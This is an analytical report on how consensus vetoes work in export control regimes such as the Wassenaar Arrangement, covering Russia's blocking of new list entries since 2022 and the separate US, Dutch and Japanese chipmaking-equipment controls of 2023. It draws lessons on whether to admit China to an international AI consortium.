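# Rival members' vetoes in export control regimes, and what they mean for admitting China to an AI consortium

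## What are export control regimes, and how do they decide?

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree which goods and technologies each of them will license for export under its own law. The four regimes cover nuclear technology, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms and a wide range of industrial technology. All four decide by consensus, so any one member can veto a decision. Russia belongs to three of them. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia has used its veto since invading Ukraine in 2022 to keep several new entries off the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

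That record is relevant to several proposals for an international consortium through which governments would jointly develop or restrain the most advanced AI. The designers of these proposals have to decide whether to include China, which might race against the members or retaliate if excluded, but might be able to block their decisions if admitted. A member's power to block depends on what the members have agreed to decide together, and in the export control regimes that is less than it first appears.

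Governments enforce export controls through licences. A company that wants to ship a controlled product abroad applies to its own government, and an official decides whether to allow the shipment. According to the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a government may consider the destination and the security situation around it, the sensitivity of the item, and the buyer's credentials and declared use. Most applications succeed. In *Revising export control lists*, a study of how the regimes write their lists, Evans (2014) treats the power to refuse when circumstances change as the reason for having the system.

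Dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, are harder to classify than plainly military goods such as tanks. A control list identifies which dual-use items need a licence by technical description rather than product name. Evans notes that the European Union's list has an entry for cameras that contain a certain type of heat-sensing detector with a response between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, but none for "infrared cameras". A licensing officer has to judge whether the camera in an application fits the description. Wassenaar members keep two lists. The Munitions List has 22 categories of equipment designed for military use. The Dual-Use List has more than 1,000 items, with separate categories for electronics and computers, so arguments about AI chips tend to take place in Wassenaar.

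A government could write such a list by itself, and many add their own entries. Governments coordinate because a country that controls a product alone may lose the sale to a foreign competitor while the buyer gets the product anyway.

The founding years and membership sizes below come from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, with sizes as of the end of 2023. The Australia Group's 43 members include the European Union, which has full voting rights there.

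| Regime | What it covers | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974) | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group (1985) | Goods and technology for making chemical and biological weapons | 43 | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 35 | Yes | No |
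| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 42 | Yes | No |

None of the four regimes is based on a treaty. Their guidelines and lists bind members politically but not legally, as Brockmann and Héau point out. An agreed list entry applies to exporters only once a national government writes it into its own rules.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar grew out of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which targeted particular countries. The United States and six allies founded CoCom in 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and by the mid-1980s its targets also included China. CoCom operated out of the US embassy in Paris and kept its lists secret. Its members could rule on individual exports, a power that none of today's regimes has. If France wanted to sell a listed computer to China, Evans explains, it first had to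 get CoCom's approval.

CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), they had concluded that an East–West focus was no longer the right basis for export controls and wanted an arrangement to deal with the spread of arms and dual-use technology in general. Russia joined the talks in September 1995, along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Thirty-three states approved the founding text in July 1996. They had tried in April but suspended the meeting because they could not reach consensus.

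Russia was brought into the Wassenaar Arrangement partly for commercial reasons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference entry *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the American and Russian presidents agreed at the Vancouver summit in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. CoCom was an obvious obstacle. There was also a security reason, because the new arrangement was meant to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons in any region, and its members could hardly do that without one of the largest arms exporters. As a member, Russia would have to report its arms deliveries to the others twice a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) gives this transparency as the argument for Russian membership. It also mentions an expected improvement in Russia's exports to unstable regions, which in the centre's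 judgment never came. The fact sheet was written with hindsight, however, so it is weaker evidence of what the founders were thinking than the summit record.

The founders wrote the change of purpose into the founding document, the Initial Elements. Under it, members may not aim the arrangement at "any state or group of states" or use it to obstruct genuine civil trade. A member can still cite these clauses to resist a control aimed at one country or a control on an ordinary commercial product.

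They also dropped CoCom's strongest power, which was to block a member's exports. Evans writes that many of CoCom's members were keen to end American dominance over their exports. Under the Initial Elements, the decision to allow or refuse an export is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Russia and Ukraine went further and added a footnote stating that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list that helps them select goods for control. France shared the footnote until 2009, when it asked the others to remove its name.

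### A proposal's year

Only member states can propose changes to the control list. A proposal starts when a defence ministry notices a technology that the list does not cover, or when a company complains to its government that it needs a licence for something its rivals sell freely. The proposal form has thirteen headings, and the government makes its main argument under the technical justification. In a 2007 example that Evans quotes, the sponsor of a change to the entry on fibre lasers argued that these lasers were small, light and efficient enough to run on batteries, and so could make a credible portable weapon for dazzling soldiers and their gunsights.

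Besides an item's military importance, the sponsor has to address whether governments can control it in practice, whether another regime already covers it, and whether states outside the arrangement supply it. Because China is outside the arrangement, anything Chinese firms sell counts as foreign supply, which is an argument against controlling it.

The sponsor uploads the proposal to a secure system in early March, and the other governments work out their positions. The proposal then goes to the Expert Group, where national specialists negotiate the wording. The group holds two formal sessions of about two weeks each, the first in spring or early summer and the second in September. It considers around 60 proposals in an average year. When Evans wrote, the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more delegates each, while Latvia and Malta rarely sent anyone. Some proposals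 go through quickly. Delegates form technical working groups for the difficult ones, and at the end of the first session they poll every state's position on every proposal. Over the summer they negotiate informally, looking for a threshold that every state can accept.

If nobody objects in September, the text goes to the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members in Vienna, usually in early December. The plenary has two days for all its business, including the budget, and most attendees took no direct part in the negotiations. A state that cannot approve a change is expected to give a political explanation there. The experts therefore try to settle every political dispute beforehand.

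As a result, outsiders can seldom tell that a member has vetoed a proposal. The proposal doesn't leave the Expert Group, and because members keep their deliberations confidential, outsiders may learn only that there was no agreement. Delegates can carry a stuck proposal over to the next year, but by an unwritten rule they do so for three years at most. The sponsor then has to withdraw it and start again with a new text.

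Members can also object for reasons unrelated to the item. Evans reported in 2014 that several states had at some point vetoed every list change in a given year to make a larger political point. He was writing about the regimes in general, well before 2022, so the practice did not begin with Russia.

After the plenary, members put the changes into national law. Some countries use the Wassenaar lists directly, so they finish at once. Others need most of a year to translate the changes and fit them into their own regulations. In the latest full round, members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025), and the new lists came out on 5 December (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025). The European Commission did not update the EU's list to match until September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export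 controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

Even a proposal that nobody opposes needs a year or more to become an enforceable rule. Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies write in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that adding a new technology can take up to three years. Such delays were a problem for fast-moving technology long before Russia made them worse. In the 1990s members defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance", a measure that CoCom had made up and no manufacturer used. A revision took about two years to reach national law, and computers were likely to double in performance in the meantime, so negotiators were, as Evans describes it, playing a guessing game about where to set the limit.

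### What one member can stop

The consensus rule is a single sentence in the Initial Elements: all decisions "will be reached by consensus of the Participating States". The document does not define consensus, and it has no exception for urgent matters and no fallback vote. Members do not have to approve a decision explicitly. In 2004, for example, they amended an appendix by a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline.

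The consensus rule also covers the budget, guidelines, changes to the founding document and the admission of new members. An applicant has to show that it makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference, follows non-proliferation policies and enforces its export controls. Meeting these criteria does not guarantee entry, because admission still needs consensus. The United States announced its support for India's membership in November 2010, but the members did not admit it until December 2017, according to NTI. If China applied, the United States, Russia or Malta could each block its admission alone.

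Every member has a say over who is admitted, but the Initial Elements contain no provision for suspending or expelling a member. CSIS notes that removing Russia would require a decision by all 42 members, including Russia. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who compare five security agreements for lessons about AI in *Governing dual-use technologies*, also judge removal infeasible and add that some other members would oppose it.

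When a member blocks a change to the list, the old list remains in place. The lists also stayed the same in 2020, when members cancelled all their meetings because of the pandemic and the 2019 versions remained in force. A veto therefore protects existing controls as much as it prevents new ones. Russia can keep a new chip tool off the common list, but it cannot remove an item that the United States wants to keep.

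Members cannot veto each other's national policies. By general understanding, a member may add items to its own control list, though it should not drop agreed ones. If Russia blocks an entry on quantum computers, Japan can still control them itself. Members cannot veto each other's individual exports either. If one member refuses a licence for an item on the more sensitive parts of the Dual-Use List, another may approve an essentially identical sale. If it does so within three years of the refusal, it must notify all members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, but it does not have to stop the sale.

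This is why some reference works say that members have no veto. NTI lists "the absence of a veto of revisions of these lists" among the differences from CoCom. Taken literally, that is wrong, because it contradicts the founding document, and Evans states that governments hold veto power in the regimes. But NTI adds that governments may choose whether to follow the consensus on restrictions, and in that sense it is right, since no member's objection determines what another member controls at home. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes the narrower claim that nobody can veto a proposed export, which is correct for Wassenaar. It adds that CoCom had no such veto either, which is hard to reconcile with Evans's account of CoCom approving individual sales. Wassenaar also lacks a "no undercut" rule, a promise not to make a sale that another member has refused.

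A veto therefore prevents the other members from adding an item to the common list, which also influences controls outside the regime. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are among the non-members that adopt similar controls, according to CSIS. When one member blocks an item, these governments cannot adopt it from the list, so anyone who wants it controlled there has to ask each government separately.

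## What has Russia blocked since 2022, and what has still been agreed?

Russia has kept several new items off the Wassenaar lists since it invaded Ukraine, but the members have still changed the lists every year. The changes are much better documented than the vetoes. After each plenary, the chair publishes a statement of what the members adopted, and the new lists go online. Outsiders have to piece together which proposals failed and which states objected from officials who chose to talk and researchers with contacts in the regimes.

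The adopted changes in the table below come from the chairs' statements. The failures come from SIPRI's yearbooks. The source for 2022 is a chapter by Kolja Brockmann, for 2023 a chapter by Brockmann and Héau, and for 2025 *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI's summary of the latest chapter.

| Plenary | New controls | Changes to existing entries | Failed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov–1 Dec 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers, some lasers, submunitions and grenades, aircraft ground equipment, satellite-navigation jammers, inertial measurement equipment | Quantum technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), communications interception, drone jamming |
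| 30 Nov 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, optical sensors, some rocket propulsion, encryption, lawful interception | US proposals on quantum technologies; other key emerging technologies |
| 4–5 Dec 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft and their components; technology for making metal alloy powders used in additive manufacturing | Control systems for submersibles, directed-energy weapons, some substrates for semiconductor manufacturing | Not known item by item |
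| 3–4 Dec 2025 | None mentioned | Lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, ceramic composites; some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems removed | Several additions, which SIPRI attributes to a Russian veto |

### What the members agreed

Governments submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review, according to Brockmann. That is far more than the yearly average of about 60 that Evans gave, possibly because work had piled up since the members' last plenary in 2019. Neither Brockmann nor the chair says how many passed, so the success rate can't be calculated.

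Russia had been at war for nine months when it consented to the 2022 changes, some of which covered items with clear military uses. The members agreed to control a type of motor that drives submarines, and they updated the entry on equipment for jamming satellite navigation. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) also reports that they confirmed earlier controls on sub-orbital craft, digital investigation tools and technology for lawful interception (authorised tapping of communications). Russia could have blocked this step too, which Brockmann explains was done by deleting "validity notes" that had apparently made the three entries provisional.

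In 2023 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components, though its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) did not identify the components. Earlier that year, the Dutch trade minister had warned that Russia might block a proposal on equipment for making advanced chips. Whatever happened to that proposal, Russia was evidently willing to control some electronics manufacturing equipment.

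Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have partly agreed on controls for additive manufacturing, which were still unresolved at the end of 2022. In 2024 they adopted a control on technology for producing the metal powders that high-performance printers use, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The printers themselves seem to have remained in dispute, since the European Union added additive manufacturing machines to its own list in 2025.

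The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2025 plenary appears to have produced the least. For the first time in four years, the chair mentioned no new controls, only entries that members had updated, clarified or removed. Members may still have added some, because the chair introduced the list of changes with the word "including", so it was not meant to be complete. The European Commission's September 2026 update doesn't show whether they did. According to The Brussels Times, it combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with additional commitments that EU member states had accepted within Wassenaar, and some of the new entries on chipmaking equipment could have come from either.

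Reduced US participation could also explain a year with few agreements. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its contacts with foreign governments, according to a 2026 SIPRI backgrounder. Governments submit their proposals in March, and the United States had usually sent one of the largest delegations to the expert talks. If it sent fewer people and sponsored fewer proposals, fewer would have been agreed even without a veto.

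The 2026 plenary was due in Vienna in December under a South Korean chair, and no outcome had appeared by 5 December. György Molnár, who heads the regime's secretariat, told a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in August that the lists are a public good and "are updated annually". That is accurate for every year from 2022 to 2025. *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026) does not mention vetoes, but Molnár works for all 42 members, including Russia, and could hardly have criticised one of them publicly.

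### How good is the evidence for the vetoes?

The best-documented veto concerns quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly blocked" US proposals for controls on certain quantum technologies. They cite a public conversation that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted with Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. Estevez was well placed to know what happened to his own government's proposals, but he also had an interest in blaming Russia, so "reportedly" seems about right for one side's account of a closed meeting.

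By 2026 SIPRI's researchers had dropped the qualifier. In the yearbook summary they attribute the failure of several list additions to "a Russian veto", and in the backgrounder Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta write that Russia has been vetoing new items in all three regimes to which it belongs. SIPRI staff have spoken at events of the missile regime and the Australia Group, so they probably hear a good deal about what happens inside. But they don't identify their sources or list the vetoed items. The closest they come to a list is to say that members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing in Wassenaar, and that governments later controlled them outside it.

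Readers can only infer a longer list of blocked items from what governments did next. In September 2025 the European Commission added a batch of technologies to the EU list, including quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips and high-temperature coatings. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which summarises a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the update as including technologies that Russia had blocked. The batch is not purely a list of Russian vetoes, because it also contained peptide synthesisers, machines that assemble short chains of amino acids. Such equipment falls within the field of the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote.

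Russia may not have been the only government opposed to a proposal that failed. A government with commercial doubts about a new control can stay quiet if it expects Russia to object, and the confidentiality of the talks would keep its doubts hidden. No published account identifies such a case, but some of the proposals Russia opposed might have failed even without its objection.

### Russia's reasons

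Russia's motives are harder to establish than its conduct. SIPRI's researchers do not report any Russian explanation for the vetoes. In 2025, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), a broadcaster funded by the US government, asked the Russian embassy whether Moscow was blocking a new member and, if so, why. The embassy did not respond.

One likely motive is to protect Russian industry's access to goods. When the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine restricted trade with Russia in 2022, they based their lists of banned dual-use goods partly on the regimes' control lists, as Brockmann notes. An entry that Russia approves in Vienna may therefore become one more product that Russian industry cannot buy. Russia could also make a reasonable legal argument in some of these cases, since the founding document rules out measures aimed at particular states and the United States was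 openly using controls on chips and quantum computers against China. It is not public whether Russian delegates have made that argument or objected on technical grounds.

Self-interest of this kind would explain why Russia resists controls on chips and quantum computers. It doesn't explain why Russia accepted controls on submarine motors and supersonic flight, unless Russia thinks it can make these technologies itself or doesn't expect to buy them. Unlike the protesting states that Evans described, Russia accepted at least one list change every year from 2022 to 2025.

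### Chairs, statements and new members

In the missile and nuclear regimes, members have disagreed over who presides and what they say in public. Russia held the rotating chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime when it invaded Ukraine. Most of the other members, including the heads of the regime's working groups, stopped cooperating with the Russian chair. He continued making official visits to explain the regime to outsiders, largely without his colleagues. He went to Belarus within a week of the invasion and later to the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan. The breakdown therefore began both because other members refused to work with Russia and because Russia withheld its consent.

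Neither regime agreed on a public statement after its plenary in 2022 or 2023. Brockmann and Héau attribute both this and the failure to agree on future chairs to Russia. Only a handful of states seemed acceptable to Russia as chair, and Brazil ended up leading both regimes at once for much of 2023–24. The regimes used to have trouble finding volunteers to chair, but by 2023 several states were offering and one or a few members were turning them down. The blame is less clear for the statements than for the chairs, because Ukraine also belongs to both regimes and could veto any text that did not mention the war, while Russia could veto any that condemned it.

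Wassenaar avoided this problem because its plenary ends with a statement by the chair, which does not need consensus as the missile and nuclear regimes' statements do. The chairs have still been cautious. From 2022 to 2025 they referred to "areas of conflict" and never to Ukraine or the invasion. Wassenaar has also kept filling its posts. India, Italy, Japan and South Korea followed Ireland as chair, although all but India take part in sanctions on Russia. In 2022 the members agreed to appoint Molnár, a Hungarian diplomat, to run the secretariat.

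Technical work continued even in the two regimes with the worst political disputes. In July 2023, the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its controls on the production of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The missile regime made only editorial changes and clarifications in 2022.

Russia has, however, been accused of blocking new members. Montenegro began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago and considers that it meets all the formal conditions. *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), an RFE/RL report republished by The Geopost, cites a Montenegrin government document on the country's progress towards EU membership, which said Russia had been "obstructing" the admission of new members for some time. The verb is "sabotaging" in BalkanWeb's version, *Analysis of how Russia is blocking Montenegro's accession*, so the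 exact wording is uncertain. The accusation is official, but Montenegro is a disappointed applicant and does not sit in the meetings. The European Commission has written that "one of the participating countries" blocked Albania's accession, without naming the country.

Russia cannot be the only reason applicants have been kept out. Wassenaar last admitted a member in 2017, more than four years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has admitted nobody since 2013. Other members have also kept applicants out. China applied to the missile regime, the Australia Group and Wassenaar in the 2000s. SIPRI reports that its applications stalled because members had doubts about its proliferation record, and that China then lost interest. The published history of obstruction before 2022 is patchy and does not show how often Russia used its veto then.

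### What the Australia Group manages without Russia

The Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons, is the obvious comparison because it also decides by consensus but has never had Russia as a member. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, judges it the most consistent of the four regimes at agreeing on list changes. In 2022 its members added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin. In 2023 they added dipropylamine, which can be used to make chemical weapons. They updated the list in June 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024), and again in 2026.

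The Australia Group can also discuss Russia. Its chair's statement from June 2026 records members' concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny (Australia Group, 2026). It also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries whose chemical and biological weapons activities worry members.

On other counts the group has done no better than Wassenaar, so Russia's absence has evidently not been enough to make a consensus body act quickly. The group has carried out no major reform in ten years and has admitted no new member since India in 2018. Brockmann reports that some observers had expected more from such like-minded states, and that outsiders accuse the group, like the other regimes, of being slow on emerging technologies. Their reasons include its infrequent meetings (at most two a year), a lack of interest from senior politicians,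 and the consensus rule itself.

Albania and Montenegro associated themselves with the group in 2025 by declaring themselves "adherents", which are states that publicly commit to following its guidelines and lists without being members. They were the first to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Adherents have no vote. Members cannot veto a state's declaration because it does not need their approval.

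Comparison with the Australia Group is a weak test of how Wassenaar would work without Russia. Two global treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and no member of the Australia Group claims a right to make them. Wassenaar's members all buy and sell conventional arms, and many compete commercially in the electronics they are supposed to restrict. Australia also chairs its group permanently and supplies the secretariat, so initiatives do not lapse as they can when a one-year chair leaves. Brockmann credits this arrangement and the members' shared outlook for the group's continuity. A better test would compare each regime's output before and after 2022, since the Australia Group may always have found agreement easier. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

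### Would the newest controls have been slow anyway?

Controls on emerging technology would take a long time to agree even without Russia. In the chapter on 2022, Brockmann expected the proposals on quantum technologies, additive manufacturing, interception and drone jamming to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". With a new technology, nobody is yet sure which measurable characteristics a list entry should name. Writing about the Australia Group, Brockmann adds that governments may hold back because they want to support scientific cooperation and do not want to lose business before the risks are clear.

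Technical difficulty explains the missing additions better for 2022 than for 2025. According to CSIS, adding a new technology can take up to three years, and by the end of 2023 the members had been discussing the main emerging technologies for several years. Meanwhile, a growing number of governments, and then the EU, put controls on items from the Wassenaar talks into their own law, which required them to settle on definitions that a customs officer could apply. Once that many members are enforcing a control at home, technical difficulty is a poor explanation for its absence from the common list, and an objection by one or more members is more likely. SIPRI's summary for 2025 attributes the missing additions directly to Russia, whereas the chapter on 2023 gave the pace of technology and geopolitical division as joint causes.

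Some critics, mostly in the United States, have concluded from this that the regimes have failed and that governments should replace or supplement them. Brockmann and Héau answer that these critics tend to judge Wassenaar by its usefulness in strategic competition, when its purpose is international stability. That is a fair point, but the critics' complaint still has some force when Wassenaar is judged by its founders' purpose. Advanced chips and quantum computers have military uses, and keeping the list up to date with such technology is part of the job the members gave themselves.

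The regime as a whole is not paralyzed, however. Its members have maintained a list of more than 1,000 dual-use items through nearly five years of war between two of them, and they added to it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The admission of new members is paralyzed, and work on quantum computers and more advanced semiconductor technology nearly is, because members continue to discuss the most important proposals but do not agree on them. These technologies make up a small part of the list, but they matter most for AI because they include the chips that train the models and the machines that make those chips.

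## Did Russia's veto cause the chip controls of 2023?

Russia's veto did not cause the chip controls of 2023, although it limited which control lists the Netherlands and Japan could put them on and how many other governments could follow. The United States had already restricted chipmaking equipment to hold back China, and it pressed both countries to do the same.

The three governments never left the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each allowed for it to adopt the same controls later, so the question is why they acted without it first. The opposite view, that Russia pushed them out of the regime, usually starts from Wassenaar's troubles. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, refers to "the freeze of the Wassenaar Arrangement due to Russia's actions". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, difficulties in reaching consensus have led some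 American policymakers to favour working with smaller groups of like-minded states.

### What each government restricted

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition tools lay down thin films, lithography tools print a pattern on them with light, and etching tools remove the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. Between these steps other machines clean, heat and inspect the wafer. The industry labels each generation of chips with a size in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and a lower number means a more advanced chip.

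On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China by requiring a licence for high-performance chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The tool list had 11 types with no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

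A broader control covered any American item, however ordinary, that was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) defines these as logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, short-term memory at 18 nm or below, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. According to CSIS, the 14 nm factories of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, could expect to be refused any American tool, while its 28 nm factories could still buy all but the most advanced ones.

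The bureau's controls also covered more than American exports. Under a "foreign direct product rule", a chip made in Taiwan with American technology or software may need a US licence before it goes to China. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the equipment was not American.

These rules left a gap, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have developed replacements for the American tools. CSIS estimated that with their help China might have recovered in a year or two. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the three governments concluded talks in Washington on 27 January 2023 by agreeing to restrict some sales of chipmaking machinery to China. They did not plan to announce the agreement, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than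 "deal". CSIS's sources confirmed that the agreement covered advanced lithography and included a commitment not to "backfill", meaning not to sell China substitutes for what the Americans had withdrawn.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Netherlands had already stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019. It was harder to decide what to do about deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, especially the immersion type, which sends light through a film of water to print finer lines. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chinas Access* (2023) cites one person familiar with the terms of the agreement, who said they included at least some DUV equipment.

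Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced her country's controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The exact thresholds followed on 30 June in the government gazette, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). An immersion scanner needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nm or less and can align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.50 nm. The order defines the first figure by calculation:

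smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It is about 1.35 in the best immersion scanners and 0.93 in the best dry ones, and both types use 193 nm light. The formula gives about 36 nm for immersion scanners and 52 nm for dry ones, so the 45 nm limit separates the two. The alignment limit exempts less precise immersion scanners. ASML, the Dutch scanner maker, had expected the controls to start with its NXT:2000i model, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer*.

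The Dutch order also covers three kinds of deposition equipment. One lays down the metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage, another grows crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium, and the third fills gaps narrower than 25 nm with insulation. The order includes EUV pellicles, the thin covers that protect the patterned plate inside a scanner, and the machines that make pellicles. Officials expected only 24 licence applications initially and about 20 a year after that.

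Japan's list was longer. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 types of equipment, grouped by production step in its *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). Eleven were for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The lithography items included immersion scanners, and the etching items included tools for making the three-dimensional structures in the newest chips.

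In *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre that works closely with industry, compared the draft with the American list. It found that one of the draft's 11 deposition entries covered about 95 per cent of the American equipment category, and that the other ten covered tools the Americans had not listed there. The Dutch and Japanese lists did not match exactly either. In its detailed comments on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その２）* (2023), CISTEC asked METI to consider an alignment limit for immersion scanners, with a future regime agreement in mind.

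| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In stages from 7 October 2022 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment | 11 listed types, plus any US item for advanced chip factories in China | Immersion lithography, some deposition tools, EUV pellicles and machines to make them | 23 types across six production steps |
| Finished chips | Yes | No | No |
| Destination | China | Anywhere outside the EU | Anywhere |
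| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case, with easier bulk licences for 42 countries and territories |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | National controls under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |

Only the American rule names China. The Dutch measure is "country-neutral", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that Japan's controls also apply regardless of destination. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then Japan's trade minister, denied that the controls targeted any country.

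In practice, Japan did distinguish between destinations. CISTEC worked out that the 42 places eligible for bulk licences were all the other Wassenaar members except Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Exporters needed an individual licence for about 160 other countries, including China. The three governments had just agreed in private to limit sales to China, so the neutral wording is weak evidence of their purpose.

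### The evidence for blaming Russia

Schreinemacher's letter is the best evidence that Russia's veto mattered. She wrote that the Netherlands preferred multilateral controls because they are the most effective, and that it would submit proposals in Wassenaar. But she thought the chance of consensus was small, because Russia "is also a member and can block the proposal". Her letter is better evidence than an explanation given years later, because Dutch delegates sit in the Wassenaar talks and she wrote while the government was still preparing the measure.

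In her next paragraph, however, she gives a different reason for the national list. The government considered it necessary to control the technology as soon as possible, so it would set up its own list alongside the Wassenaar proposal, to complement it. A Dutch minister who was confident of winning consensus would have faced the same delay and could have given the same reason.

The evidence from Japan is similar. CISTEC wrote in its comments to METI, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その１）* (2023), that Russia's membership had made agreement in Wassenaar difficult and that the new controls seemed to be based on that premise. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal, describes the controls as a departure from Japan's practice of controlling only items on multilateral lists. Something must have changed for Japan to give up that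 practice, and the veto is one possible explanation.

Russia's veto was probably not the main cause. CISTEC connects the controls to a government advisory report of June 2021, eight months before the invasion. The report proposed that small groups of countries with the relevant technology and shared aims act together. CISTEC names the American rule of October 2022 as the immediate trigger. METI said that the controls would complement Wassenaar and that it had considered what other countries were doing about chipmaking equipment.

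American officials have blamed Russia too. Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, said in November 2023 that Russia "has hampered the updating of controls on emerging technologies". According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023), she also complained that the regimes were slow and needed unanimity. Both would have been true without Russia. She said the United States imposed the chip controls because it "could not wait".

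Some of what the Dutch and Japanese governments said deserves less weight. CISTEC complained that Washington's surprise move, which also applied to many foreign companies, had left both governments busy denying that they were following the United States. A minister could cite Russia's veto to justify a national measure without mentioning American pressure or China. Schreinemacher's forecast was still reasonable, and commentary such as the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023) made the same one, but a public letter like this is unlikely to contain all of a government's reasons.

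### Why Washington went first

The United States imposed its controls nearly eight weeks before the 2022 Wassenaar plenary, the first since the invasion, without waiting to see whether Russia would block anything there. The bureau wrote in the rule's preamble that the regimes might adopt the same controls later, in which case it would replace its unilateral controls with multilateral ones. Semiconductors had not been off limits in the regimes either. The bureau listed new multilateral controls on advanced semiconductor technology in its press release, among its measures of the previous few months.

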